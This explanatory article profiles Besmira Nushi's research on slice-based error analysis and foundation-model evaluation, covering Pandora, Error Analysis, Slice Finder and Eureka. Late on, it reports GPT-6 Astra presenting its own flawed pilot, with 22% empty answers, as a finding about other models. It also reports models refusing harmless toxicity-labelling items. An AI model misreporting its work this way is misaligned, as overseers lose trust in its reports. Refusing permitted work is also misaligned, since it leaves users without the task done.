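# Besmira Nushi on failure analysis and reliability evaluation of AI models

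## Who Besmira Nushi is and why a single accuracy score is not enough

Besmira Nushi is a computer scientist from Albania who studies on which inputs and for which people machine learning systems fail, and how developers can find out. She spent most of the past decade at Microsoft Research and had moved to the chip maker NVIDIA by the end of 2025. Much of her work, nearly all of it co-authored, starts from the complaint that developers usually describe a model by a single figure, such as 95% accuracy, which doesn't show when the model is likely to be wrong.

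### From crowdsourcing to evaluation

Nushi earned a diploma in informatics from the University of Tirana in 2007 and a double master's degree from RWTH Aachen in Germany and the University of Trento in Italy in 2011, according to her Microsoft Research staff page. She completed her doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2016, with Donald Kossmann and Andreas Krause as advisers.

The thesis, *Quality Control and Optimization for Hybrid Crowd-Machine Learning Systems* (2016), is about crowdsourcing, in which researchers give small tasks, such as labelling pictures, to large numbers of people online. Most of it concerns the quality and price of the labels. Crowd workers make mistakes, and workers from the same group may make the same ones, so a tenth opinion from that group can add very little. Nushi's Access Path Model represents the crowd as groups, accounts for the correlation between answers, and spreads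 a fixed budget over the groups expected to add the most new information.

The last part of the thesis is already failure analysis. Many systems chain several learned components together, and when the final output is bad, it is hard to tell which component engineers should work on. Nushi had crowd workers correct one component's output by hand, passed the corrected output to the rest of the system, and measured how much the final output improved. Designers could then see how much a fix would help before building it. Her test case was a system that writes captions for photographs.

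Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research had mentored Nushi during an internship, and Horvitz was one of her thesis examiners. She joined them after her doctorate. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists 18 by Nushi between 2017 and 2026, all co-written, nine with Horvitz and eight with Kamar. In 2019 she was a senior researcher in Microsoft's Adaptive Systems and Interaction group. By January 2024 she was a principal researcher in the company's AI Frontiers lab, where she worked on foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then put to many uses. That lab developed the Eureka evaluation framework.

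In December 2025, Nushi's Bluesky profile read "AI/ML, Responsible AI @Nvidia". She was still working on evaluation, and co-wrote *The Open Evaluation Standard* with Mard, Hulseman and colleagues. *The Open Evaluation Standard* explains how outsiders can rerun NVIDIA's evaluation of its Nemotron 3 Nano model from published recipes and configurations.

### Test sets, benchmarks and slices

Developers measure how well a model works by running it on a test set, a collection of examples that have known answers and were kept out of the training data. A benchmark is a test set with a scoring rule that many groups share so that they can compare their models, often on a public leaderboard. The result is usually an aggregate score, one number for the whole test set. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of examples the model gets right.

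A slice is a part of the test set whose examples share a stated property. Patients over seventy, photographs taken at night, and questions about chemistry could each be a slice. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting performance separately for each slice.

The two kinds of report can differ widely. Suppose a hospital tests two classifiers, A and B, on the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom belong to a group that is rare in the training data.

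| | Patients | Errors of A | Accuracy of A | Errors of B | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 100 | 40 | 60% | 6 | 94% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 10 | 98.9% | 54 | 94% |
| Whole test set | 1,000 | 50 | 95% | 60 | 94% |

A leaderboard would rank A first, which is right for most patients but badly wrong for the small group. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each slice, weighted by slice size (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 98.9% ≈ 95%), so a small slice has little effect on it. If a system errs on a share *e* of all examples, a slice that makes up a share *w* of them can have an error rate as high as *e*/*w*, up to 100%. A system with 95% overall accuracy could therefore be wrong on every example from a group that makes up 5% of the test set.

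### The argument against relying on one score

In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) give a similar medical example. Patients can find a 95% accurate diagnostic system highly unreliable if most of its errors come from reading the symptoms of an under-represented population. In *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis*, Nushi (2021) describes a traffic sign detector that does well overall but poorly in certain daylight. She writes that it is hard to describe a model's behaviour with one number, "and yet most of the research and leaderboards operate on single scores".

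Measuring accuracy on separate slices of the data is useful only if errors cluster. If they were spread evenly, every slice would show the same 95%. Nushi gave reasons to expect clustering in a Microsoft Research podcast interview, *Adaptive systems, machine learning and collaborative AI with Dr. Besmira Nushi* (2019). A learned model can err even when its code has no bugs, because the training data held too few examples of some situation or did not resemble the world in which people use the model. These errors occur where the data are thin. Her example was software that guesses gender from photographs. Models trained only on pictures of celebrities had a much higher error rate for women who had short hair, wore no eye makeup and were not smiling. She gave no figures, and one case cannot establish how common such clusters are, but it shows that errors can cluster where several properties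 combine, each of which seems too harmless for a developer to think of checking.

Uneven errors matter because people use a score to decide whether to trust a system. In the hospital example, suppose (still with invented numbers) that a doctor working alone would be right for 90% of patients in either group. Someone who knows only the averages, 95% for classifier A and 90% for the doctor, lets A decide every case and gets 950 correct diagnoses. Someone who knows A's accuracy in each group lets it decide for the 900 patients and leaves the other 100 to the doctor, which gives 890 plus 90, or 980 correct diagnoses. The 30 extra correct diagnoses come entirely from knowing when to override the classifier.

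Nushi called the property that makes this possible "predictability of errors" and counted it, with interpretability, among the qualities a system needs to work alongside a person. She said in the Microsoft Research interview that developers had so far optimised AI to perform well alone, and that a system that shares a task with a human should meet other standards too. In the hospital example, the doctor has to be able to tell, while seeing the patient, that this patient belongs to the group on which A does badly. If analysts can recognise a group only once they have the right answer, identifying it may help them repair the system, but it doesn't help the person deciding whether to override it.

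The same reasoning applies to what a seller tells a buyer. Nushi wanted reports that break performance down by condition, showing for example that a system is 90% accurate for one group of people but 50% accurate if they stand in a particular pose, so it should not be used then. At the time, she said, developers could not really tell users how a system would perform. She has made few public remarks on the wider risks of AI, but when asked what kept her up at night, she said she worried that researchers would build things "isolated from the world and maybe not safe". She also thought there should be some protocol for buyers to declare in which scenarios and for what reasons they will use a product. These declarations would complement the reports, because a list of the conditions under which a system fails protects people only if somebody compares it with the conditions of actual use.

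The last part of the argument is that evaluation should guide repair. A developer who knows that 40 of a model's 50 errors come from one group in ten knows where to collect data, which they could not learn from a 95% accuracy score alone. For this reason, Nushi asked engineers to store the result for every example as well as the average, so that software can search the results for pockets of error. Pandora, the method of the 2018 paper, and the later Error Analysis tool both do this. She also described using the findings in training. Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. Developers can add a weighted term for predictable errors to that loss, or rule out any model that falls below a set level on such a measure. This may lower average accuracy, a trade-off that Nushi said the developer should see and decide on.

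### Foundation models and the trouble with benchmarks

These arguments date from a time when the typical system gave one checkable answer, such as a label or a yes or no. In *Evaluation and Understanding of Foundation Models*, presented at the Microsoft Research Forum on 30 January 2024, Nushi (2024) described why evaluation had become harder. Long, open-ended outputs are difficult to grade at scale. New abilities often have no benchmark, and on existing benchmarks, models may already score near the maximum or may have seen the questions in their training data. The wording of a prompt or an update to the model can matter as much as the quality of the model. There is also still a gap between evaluating a model and improving it.

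Some of the talk's results were single figures, and it did not return to the case against averages. On KITAB, a benchmark of information requests with explicit constraints, recent models satisfied the constraints in only 50% of cases. Other results were broken down by group. ToxiGen, a dataset for studying toxic text, measures harms across 13 demographic groups. In tests of image generators, some groups made up as little as 0% of the pictures for certain occupations, a failure that an average score for picture quality would not show.

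Nushi suggested one way to narrow the gap between evaluating models and improving them. Her team had studied attention, the mechanism in language models that sets how strongly each part of a text influences the processing of another, and found very weak attention patterns whenever the models made factual errors on constrained requests. She called this an important finding for the next steps in improving models. Because it is a correlation, it could help flag likely errors but doesn't show whether strengthening the attention would remove them.

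Slicing cannot solve the problem of leaked test questions, because every slice of a contaminated benchmark may be contaminated too. At NVIDIA, Nushi contributed to *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir, Bałazy and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for detecting such leaks. The method measures a language model's confidence on a benchmark problem, then measures it again after adding a few other problems from the same benchmark to the prompt. Confidence tends to rise if the benchmark was absent from the training data, because the added problems provide new information. If the model was trained on the benchmark, they provide none, and confidence stays level or drops. The method assesses a whole dataset and cannot show whether a particular question was leaked. It also responds to training on related material, such as synthetic data modelled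 on the benchmark, which a search for exact copies would miss.

### What a single score is good for

Even in the 2018 paper where they criticize aggregate scores, Nushi and colleagues write that these scores are useful for understanding performance broadly and for comparing systems. A hospital choosing among thirty classifiers, for example, needs some way to discard most of them before it studies the rest. Dunlap (2026), a Berkeley researcher who is also interested in why models fail, credits benchmarks with driving remarkable progress in AI in the talk *Evaluation beyond benchmarks*, but calls them an increasingly small part of evaluation now that people use models for open-ended tasks.

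A single score also requires less data, since the hospital needs only the right diagnosis for each patient. To score slices separately, it needs each patient's age, sex, ethnicity or whatever else defines the slices, and people may not want to share that. When her interviewer pointed out that many people refuse to have their pictures in anyone's dataset, Nushi acknowledged a tension between collecting data ethically and having accurate data, and said the industry needed a standard process for dealing with it.

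Chance also affects these scores, especially for small groups. With 950 correct answers out of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the hospital's overall accuracy runs from about 93.5% to 96%. For the small group, with 60 correct out of 100, it runs from about 50% to 69%. That interval is wide, but all of it is far below the 98.9% accuracy for everyone else, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the group had only ten patients and the classifier were right about six of them, the interval would run from about 30% to more than 80%, and the hospital would have learned almost nothing about the classifier's accuracy for that group.

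In April 2025 Nushi objected on Bluesky to results on "tiny datasets with no error bars", naming the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition whose problems serve as a benchmark. Each edition has about 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by more than three percentage points. Many slices of larger benchmarks are no bigger. Meeting both of her demands, for finer slices and for accurate error bars, requires much larger test sets or better statistics. In a report for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) fit an explicit statistical model to benchmark results to separate the sources of variation and estimate how difficult each question is. Models of this kind can also make the estimate for a small slice more stable by moving it part of the way towards the overall average, with a larger adjustment when the slice has fewer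 examples.

Searching through many slices also risks finding weaknesses that aren't real. Ten yes-or-no properties define 20 slices by one property and another 180 by a pair of them. If a classifier's errors were spread evenly, and an analyst flagged every slice whose error rate looked high by a test with a one-in-twenty false alarm rate, about ten of the 200 would still be flagged. The analyst can guard against this by checking each flagged slice on examples that weren't used in the search, but such examples are hardest to get for rare groups.

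## Finding the conditions under which a system fails: Pandora and the Error Analysis tool

Nushi's work on describing failures grew out of the method in her thesis, in which crowd workers correct one component of a system at a time to show which repair would help most. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) applied this method to an image captioner with three components. A visual detector takes a photograph and outputs words from a 1,000-word vocabulary, each with a confidence score. A language model builds the 500 most likely sentences from those words without access to the photograph. A reranker then compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one.

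Before any correction, crowd workers found the caption satisfactory for 57.8% of 1,000 images. Correcting the language model's output raised this to 59.3%, correcting the detector's to 68.0%, and correcting the reranker's to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. The designers had expected work on the detector to help more than work on the reranker.

Some corrections made the output worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed that word, the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a sentence about a person instead.

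These gains are closer to upper limits than to forecasts, because human corrections simulated a nearly perfect component. The reranker's figure is especially generous, since workers both picked the final caption and judged the result. From the full set of corrections, which cost $1,850, the designers could tell which component to work on, but not which kinds of photograph the captioner handled badly.

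### How Pandora works

Nushi and colleagues took up that second problem in their 2018 paper on Pandora. They reused the captioner and the workers' corrections for the 1,000 images, which had been randomly sampled from MSCOCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. The analysis has four steps.

1. Workers look at each image with its caption and report whether the caption would be satisfactory as a description for a visually impaired person. The majority answer becomes the label.
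2. Software groups the images by topic, using the list of objects in each. It starts with every image in a cluster of its own and keeps merging the closest clusters. The study used 30 clusters. Because the merges form a hierarchy, a designer can join neighbours such as skiing and snowboarding.
3. For each cluster, software fits a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that sorts the images into groups called leaves. It chooses questions that separate satisfactory captions from unsatisfactory ones, so the path to a bad leaf describes a condition of failure. Designers can open a leaf and look at its images.
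4. Software ranks all the features by their mutual information with satisfaction, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label.

For a feature X and a label Y, mutual information is the sum of p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] over all pairs of values. It is zero if X and Y are independent. The ranking is useful alongside the tree because a tree tends to leave out features that correlate with one it has already used.

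The features can describe either the image's content or the state of the components, and come from either crowd workers or the system's own data. This gives four "views" of the same failures.

| | Crowd data | System data |
|---|---|---|
| Content view (when does the system fail?) | Objects and activities that workers think the caption should mention | Objects and activities that the detector lists |
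| Component view (how does it fail?) | Quality of each component's output, such as the share of detected words that are correct | Each component's confidence scores |

Customers can use views from crowd data to learn which photographs the system is likely to fail on. Views from system data need no human input once the tree is built, so they could be used to warn of likely failures while the system is running.

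### What Pandora found in the captioner

Caption quality varied widely by topic. In the clusters built from crowd data, workers were satisfied with every caption for vegetables and with 80% for baseball, but with only 45.5% in a cluster labelled "man", whose other common objects were phones, ties and hats.

Comparing crowd data with system data exposed faults in the detector. When the researchers built the baseball cluster from the detector's words instead of the workers', satisfaction fell from 80% to 62.8%. The captioner did well on pictures of baseball but badly on pictures the detector had mistaken for baseball. The detector also reported a cat in 20% of images, although only 3.8% contained one, so at least four in five of these detections were wrong. The word "cat" in the detector's list was therefore a useful sign of an error.

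The trees identified narrower conditions for failure. In the detector's baseball cluster, the caption was usually wrong if the detector had also listed a kite. Kitchen captions often failed when someone in the picture was standing, apparently because people preferred captions that named a more specific activity, such as cooking.

Nushi and colleagues also tested whether the trees could predict if workers would find a caption satisfactory. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the images into five parts and tests each part with a tree fitted to the other four. With content features from crowd data, the cluster trees were right for 75.6% of images, while a single tree for the whole dataset was right for 59.7%. With component features, the gap was much smaller, at 74.7% for the cluster trees and 71.1% for the single tree. Individual workers agreed with the majority 84.1% of the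 time.

Always guessing "satisfactory" would be right 57.8% of the time, so the single content tree had learned very little. For six of the crowd-data clusters, the table compares the trees' accuracy with that of always guessing the cluster's more common answer.

| Cluster | Satisfactory captions | Guessing the common answer | Content tree | Component tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
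| Snowboarding | 75.0% | 75.0% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Trains | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 83.3% |
| City scenes | 66.7% | 66.7% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Kitchen | 58.6% | 58.6% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Man | 45.5% | 54.5% | 67.5% | 84.2% |

The content tree does not improve on guessing for trains, but the component tree improves on it by almost 30 points for "man". Across the ten clusters that the paper lists, guessing averages about 71% and the content trees about 81%. The trees therefore find some pattern in the failures, but part of their lead over the single tree comes from the clustering alone. The paper gives neither the sizes of these clusters nor results for the other twenty, so it is impossible to calculate exactly how much. Nine of the ten listed clusters also have a higher proportion of satisfactory captions than the dataset as a whole, so many of the failures must lie in "man" or in the clusters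 that the paper leaves out.

The clusters are also small. Dividing a thousand images into 30 clusters gives an average of about 33 per cluster, leaving roughly 27 to fit a tree and seven to test it in each round. If the baseball cluster is of average size, its ten-point gain amounts to about three images.

Pandora also needs a good deal of paid human judgement, and it works only if people can interpret the system's input and the outputs its components pass to one another. A single large network has no such intermediate outputs to correct, and Nushi and colleagues left networks of this kind to future work. The study only describes and predicts failures, so it does not show that designers with Pandora's reports would build a better captioner.

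### Error rate and error coverage

Predictive accuracy may be too harsh a test for a tree whose purpose is to describe failures. Suppose a model errs on 20% of all examples, and a tree finds a leaf where it errs on 45%. The model is still right more often than not in that leaf, so the tree predicts success there, and its accuracy is no better than that of a blanket guess. An engineer would still want to know about the leaf. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, made this point and judged slices by two other quantities:

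- **Error rate** is the number of errors in a slice divided by the number of examples in it.
- **Error coverage** is the number of errors in a slice divided by the number of errors in the whole test set.

Error rate and error coverage are each easy to maximise alone. A single misclassified example is a slice with a 100% error rate, and the entire test set has 100% error coverage. The two measures can also rank slices differently. Suppose a diagnostic system makes 100 errors on 1,000 patients.

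| Slice | Patients | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred scans | 20 | 12 | 60% | 12% |
| Patients over 60 | 400 | 60 | 15% | 60% |

Blurred scans have the highest error rate, and a doctor should not trust the system on them. But fixing every error on blurred scans would remove only 12 errors, while halving the errors among older patients would remove 30. Singla and colleagues rank slices by the product of the two measures, which gives 0.072 for blurred scans and 0.09 for older patients. This ranking is reasonable for an engineer who wants to remove many errors, but poor for deciding where the system is too dangerous to use.

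Their method, Barlow, also reduces the need for crowd labels. It takes its features from a second image classifier, trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because people find the features of such networks easier to recognise. It then fits shallow decision trees to the errors of the model under study, one image class at a time. A standard classifier misclassified 30.9% of purse images. The error rate was 41.8% among those that only weakly activated a feature that seemed to respond to buckles, and these images accounted for 64% of the errors.

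A person still has to work out what each feature means. Of 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft who tried Barlow, ten could describe the features in both examples they examined, and the other four could do so in only one. Some features mixed two concepts, such as sky and wires. The patterns are also correlations, so purses without buckles might tend to have some other property that causes the errors. The practitioners proposed repairs but did not test them.

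### The Error Analysis tool

Error Analysis, which Nushi announced in February 2021, applied these ideas to ordinary tables of data. The researchers developed the open-source tool with two Microsoft engineering teams. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article on how the company turned its research into tools, Nushi said that some research ideas are "so fancy that they cannot be used in the real world". Error Analysis keeps the simplest parts of Pandora. A user supplies a model, a dataset and the correct answers, and can then look in two ways for slices of the data where the model performs badly.

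The error tree is a decision tree fitted to the model's errors, with the table's columns as features. Each node shows the error rate, the error coverage and the number of examples. The heat map is a grid of one or two features that the user chooses, with darker cells for higher error rates. It is useful when the user already suspects that certain features matter, while the tree can find combinations that nobody thought of. Users can save any slice as a "cohort" and apply either view to it.

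In the next stage, diagnosis, users can compare a cohort's data with the rest, read individual examples, and see which features most influence the model's predictions. They can also change one value for one person and see how the prediction changes.

Nushi demonstrated the tool on census records, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model's overall error rate was 23.65%, but the tree showed a rate of 96.77% for married people with more than 12 years of education and a capital gain above 4,401. A likely reason, shown in the data view, is that highly educated people were relatively scarce in the data and most of them earned more than $50,000, unlike the population as a whole.

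About 24% of the people in this dataset earn more than $50,000, so a program that always answered "less" would have almost the same error rate as Nushi's model. The demonstration model was very small, and it seems to have missed most of the high earners. The overall accuracy of 76% does not show this, but three questions in the tree are enough to find it.

In December 2021 Microsoft made Error Analysis part of a larger set of tools, which Sameki and Nushi (2021) introduced in *Responsible AI dashboard*. The company later added a library of repair techniques and a tracker that compares versions of a model on each slice of the data. According to Microsoft, the dashboard in its cloud service accepts only tabular data and models in the format of scikit-learn, a common Python library, and displays at most 5,000 data points. The open-source toolbox also has dashboards for images and text.

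The tool is still available, but its development appears to have stopped. The newest version listed on the *erroranalysis* page of DepScope, a site that tracks the health of software packages, is 0.5.5, from January 2025. Other companies still support the toolbox. Alibaba Cloud, for example, updated its customer guide, *Analyze model errors with the Responsible AI toolbox*, in March 2026.

### Telling real weaknesses from chance

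Like any search through many slices of data, Error Analysis can turn up high error rates that are due to chance. If a model errs at random on 10% of examples, then in a heat map of 100 cells with 20 examples each, about four cells will contain five or more errors, an error rate of at least 25%, even though no cell is harder than another. An error tree has the same problem, because the software picks the splits that make the error rates look most different. *Assess errors in machine learning models*, Microsoft's documentation for the tool, describes no significance test for either view. The user's main protection is to check the number of examples in each node.

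Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built a rival tool, Slice Finder, to address this problem. They note that if each test has a 5% false alarm rate, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Slice Finder compares the model's average loss on a slice with its average loss on all the other data, and the slice has to pass two checks.

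The first is a significance test, Welch's t-test, which divides the difference in average loss by the uncertainty in that difference. Even a trivial difference can pass this test if the slice is very large, so Slice Finder also requires a minimum effect size. The effect size is the difference divided by the typical spread of losses among individual examples, and it doesn't grow just because the slice is large.

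The search uses a procedure called alpha-investing to limit false alarms across many tests. It starts with a set amount of tolerated error. Each test uses up some of that amount, and each significant finding adds some back. This keeps the expected number of false findings below a chosen fraction of the expected number of all findings. Older corrections are awkward for exploring data interactively because they either require the analyst to know the number of tests in advance or become very strict as that number grows.

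Chung and colleagues also criticise the two techniques that Pandora combines. Clusters can mix many properties, which makes them hard to describe, and a decision tree puts each example in exactly one leaf, so it can miss one of two problem slices that overlap. Slice Finder can instead search combinations of features, starting with single features and adding one condition at a time. When the researchers planted bad slices in a dataset by flipping labels at random, this search located them more accurately than a decision tree, and clustering did far worse than either. That result doesn't fully apply to Pandora, whose topics were easy to name and differed greatly in quality. The objection to trees does apply to Error Analysis, though running the heat map on other features can reveal some of what the tree misses.

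*AutoSlicer* (2022) combines a significance threshold with a minimum slice size, which also shortens the search. In the imaginary heat map, requiring at least 100 examples per cell would make it extremely unlikely for a cell to show an error rate of 25% by chance. But it would also exclude any smaller group, however badly the model did on it.

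## Comparing foundation models by capability and condition: the Eureka framework

The Error Analysis tool compares a model's prediction with a known answer in each row of a table. A foundation model may reply with a paragraph, a list of books or a refusal, which developers must score before they can look for slices with many errors. *EUREKA* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presented an open-source framework for this work, a collection of difficult benchmarks and a comparison of 12 models. Nushi was one of the nine authors, all then at Microsoft Research.

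### From a free-form answer to a score

Even multiple-choice questions are hard to grade when models answer in free text. One model answers "B", another "The answer is (B)", and a third writes half a page of reasoning first. A program that accepts only the first form will mark the other two wrong, so the score will partly measure formatting. Developers therefore write rules for extracting the answer, sometimes a separate rule for each model. When no rule can work, such as for deciding whether a paragraph is toxic, they often use a second language model as the judge.

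Eureka breaks this process into reusable components. For example, in one of the two tests based on ToxiGen, the dataset of toxic and neutral statements about demographic groups, a model has to continue a series of such statements. This evaluation runs in six steps.

1. A prompt-processing component loads the statements and builds the prompts.
2. An inference component sends the prompts to the model under test (Llama 3 70B in the paper's example) and stores the replies.
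3. Prompt processing runs again and puts each reply into a template that asks for a toxicity rating from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (highly toxic).
4. Inference runs again, this time with the judge, a version of GPT-4 called GPT-4 1106 Preview.
5. A data-processing component finds the number in the judge's answer.
6. A reporting component averages the ratings over the whole dataset, over toxic and neutral prompts, and over each demographic group.

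Every component saves its output, so an engineer who sees a bad rating for one group can check whether the model's output was toxic, the judge rated it incorrectly, or the fifth step extracted the wrong number. Pandora traced a captioner's failures to its components in much the same way, but here the faulty component may be part of the evaluation itself.

### Choosing tests that models still fail

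By 2024 several leading models scored above 85% on popular benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. New models often improved by only a point or two. These saturated tests leave few errors to study, and the differences between models are too small to mean much.

Balachandran and colleagues therefore kept a benchmark only if all or roughly half of the models scored below 80% on it or on an important condition within it. Eight benchmarks passed. One was MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images such as charts, maps and chemical structures. Another was IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions that software can verify, such as a word limit.

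This rule makes the study better at finding failures but worse at measuring the models' general capability. A model that scores 50% on tasks chosen for their difficulty might do very well on most of what people ask of it.

### Three cases from the 2024 comparison

The 12 models came from six families and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the results are a snapshot of 2024.

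In **Kitab**, a model must list books by a given author that meet further constraints, such as a publication date or a title that ends with a certain letter. The researchers tested models from memory and again with a complete list of the author's books in the prompt. With two constraints besides the author, the best satisfaction rate (the share of books the model listed that met every constraint) was 44% from memory and 73% with the books supplied. The remaining books either broke a constraint or were "irrelevant", meaning they were by someone else or did not exist.

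| Model and condition | Met the constraints | Broke a constraint | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from memory | 41.5% | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, books supplied | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 40.7% | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o, books supplied | 63.0% | 36.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, from memory | 43.5% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, books supplied | 66.1% | 32.7% | 1.2% |

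Supplying the books almost eliminated irrelevant titles but did little to improve the filtering. For GPT-4o and Llama, the share of books that broke a constraint rose. Constraint satisfaction improved, but better search would not fix the remaining errors, because these models already had a perfect list to work from. Even with the books supplied, no model found more than 59% of those that met both constraints.

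Kitab also shows why the choice of test questions matters. Most models did about equally well on famous authors but differed on authors with few links from Wikipedia's various editions, for whom every model listed more irrelevant titles.

In ToxiGen's other test, the model labels a statement as toxic or neutral. The Claude models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B were less accurate on toxic statements than on neutral ones, often by more than 40 percentage points. Much of this gap came from refusals, which count as errors. Balachandran and colleagues concluded that these models were unsuitable for content moderation. A moderation system could perhaps treat a refusal as a warning sign, but its designers would first need to know how often the model refuses harmless text.

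GPT-4o was the most balanced model in this test, with 86.1% accuracy overall, but it reached only 75% on statements about Jewish people. If the 13 groups are similar in size, each has about 690 statements, so chance would account for only about three points either way. Nearly all the models had a gap of more than ten points for this group. Because models from different companies share this weakness, the cause may lie partly in the test, for example in subtler statements or less reliable labels.

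**Vision and language** tests used questions about maps, mazes and grids of objects, presented as text, as an image or as both. Most models did better with text alone and usually did worst with only the image, although people find most of these tasks easier with a picture. Exceptions included Gemini 1.5 Pro, which handled mazes much better from the image alone. Adding the image to the text gave no consistent benefit across models. A single score for "multimodal ability" would not show that a model was getting most of its answers from the text.

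### No best model, but users must choose

Balachandran and colleagues concluded that no model was best at everything, and they declined to combine the eight benchmarks into one ranking. Their image tests show how much such a ranking can depend on which tasks are included. Gemini 1.5 Pro came second of the four leading models, with an average of 79.5% over three tasks: recognising objects, naming an object inside a coloured box, and judging positions. When the researchers added a fourth task, drawing accurate boxes around objects, Gemini fell to last, though all four models were then within about one point of each other.

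A company usually has to pick one model. If it has one main use in mind, Eureka's separate results are more helpful than a ranking. In 2024, a company that wanted to filter supplied lists of documents had a reason to choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while one that wanted to detect toxic text had a reason to choose GPT-4o. A company with several uses still has to decide how much each matters, but the results offer a shortlist, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B most often outperformed the other models.

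### The argument in 2026

Eureka's designers expected to retire benchmarks as models mastered them. IFEval was already close to that point in 2024, when five of the nine language models tested scored above 80%. NVIDIA's reported results for its later Nemotron 3 Super model include IFBench, a newer test of instruction following, on which the three models compared score between 68% and 74%.

A difficult test is not necessarily a good one, however. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI announced reviews of eight benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the reviewers verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

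A recent comparison by Epoch also tests the case against single scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmark results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

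The percentage is the share of items on a marking scheme that the work satisfied. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that a model needs 100% before Epoch would hand over a task, because otherwise a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. In their October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented this as a finding about the models it was testing. Separate logs for each step, like Eureka's, are meant to expose such mistakes.

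Breaking down the index would have revealed some differences between models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that GPT-6 Astra led the earlier Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A gap of 17 points on real work is much harder to predict from even finely divided benchmark results, because the benchmarks may not contain the relevant tasks. The Epoch test therefore supports Nushi's distrust of single scores but also shows a limit of disaggregated evaluation. However, the test's October round had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation, so a few of them could shift an average considerably.

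One gap in Eureka's coverage is that all its language results are for English. Balachandran and colleagues acknowledge that other studies have found large differences between languages, and they promise broader coverage in future versions. They also criticise the usual remedy of translating an English benchmark. MGSM, for example, consists of 250 translated mathematics problems whose answers are numbers, so it hardly tests whether a model writes well in the other language. NVIDIA's results for Nemotron 3 Super include multilingual tests, but the company reports one of them, MMLU-ProX, as an average over languages, which can hide poor results in individual languages.

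### Prompts, judges and published recipes

Changing the prompt can change which model scores higher. On MMMU, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 2.2 points when the prompt asked for a direct answer, but GPT-4o won by 2.1 points when the prompt told the models to act as experts and reason step by step. Eureka uses prompts that the makers of each benchmark have checked, and publishes them. Readers can then see which prompts a comparison used, but a different reasonable prompt might still give a different winner. Running several prompts and reporting the range would be more informative, and Balachandran and colleagues said they planned to look for more efficient ways to do this.

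Judges are another source of variation. In the ToxiGen test, the researchers traced Mistral Large's apparent inconsistency across repeated runs to the judge. They ran the test three times and reported the average with its standard error to show how much the ratings fluctuate, but repetition cannot reveal a bias that is the same every time. GPT-4 1106 Preview was both the judge and one of the models under test, so it could have favoured its own writing. It gave its own text some of the worst toxicity ratings, which is mild evidence against favouritism here. But in Epoch's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The surest check is to have people rate a sample of the same texts.

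At NVIDIA, Nushi and others have extended the idea of publishing the whole procedure. NeMo Evaluator, the software that Mard and colleagues used for Nemotron 3 Nano in December 2025, runs several existing evaluation programs through one interface. It separates the scoring instructions from the system that runs the model, so another team can apply the same test on different hardware. The published recipe includes the prompts, settings and saved outputs. The aim is to keep the method consistent, even if a second run does not reproduce every output exactly.

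Such details can change a score considerably. Chlebus, in *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*, lists some that reports often leave out. For a model that searches the web, these include which search tools it had and how many times it could use them. For long answers, readers need to know how many hit the length limit and whether the evaluators scored those as zero or dropped them. Suppose a model answers 720 of 1,000 questions correctly, and another 100 answers are cut off. Its accuracy is 72% if the evaluators count the cut-off answers as wrong and 80% if they drop them.

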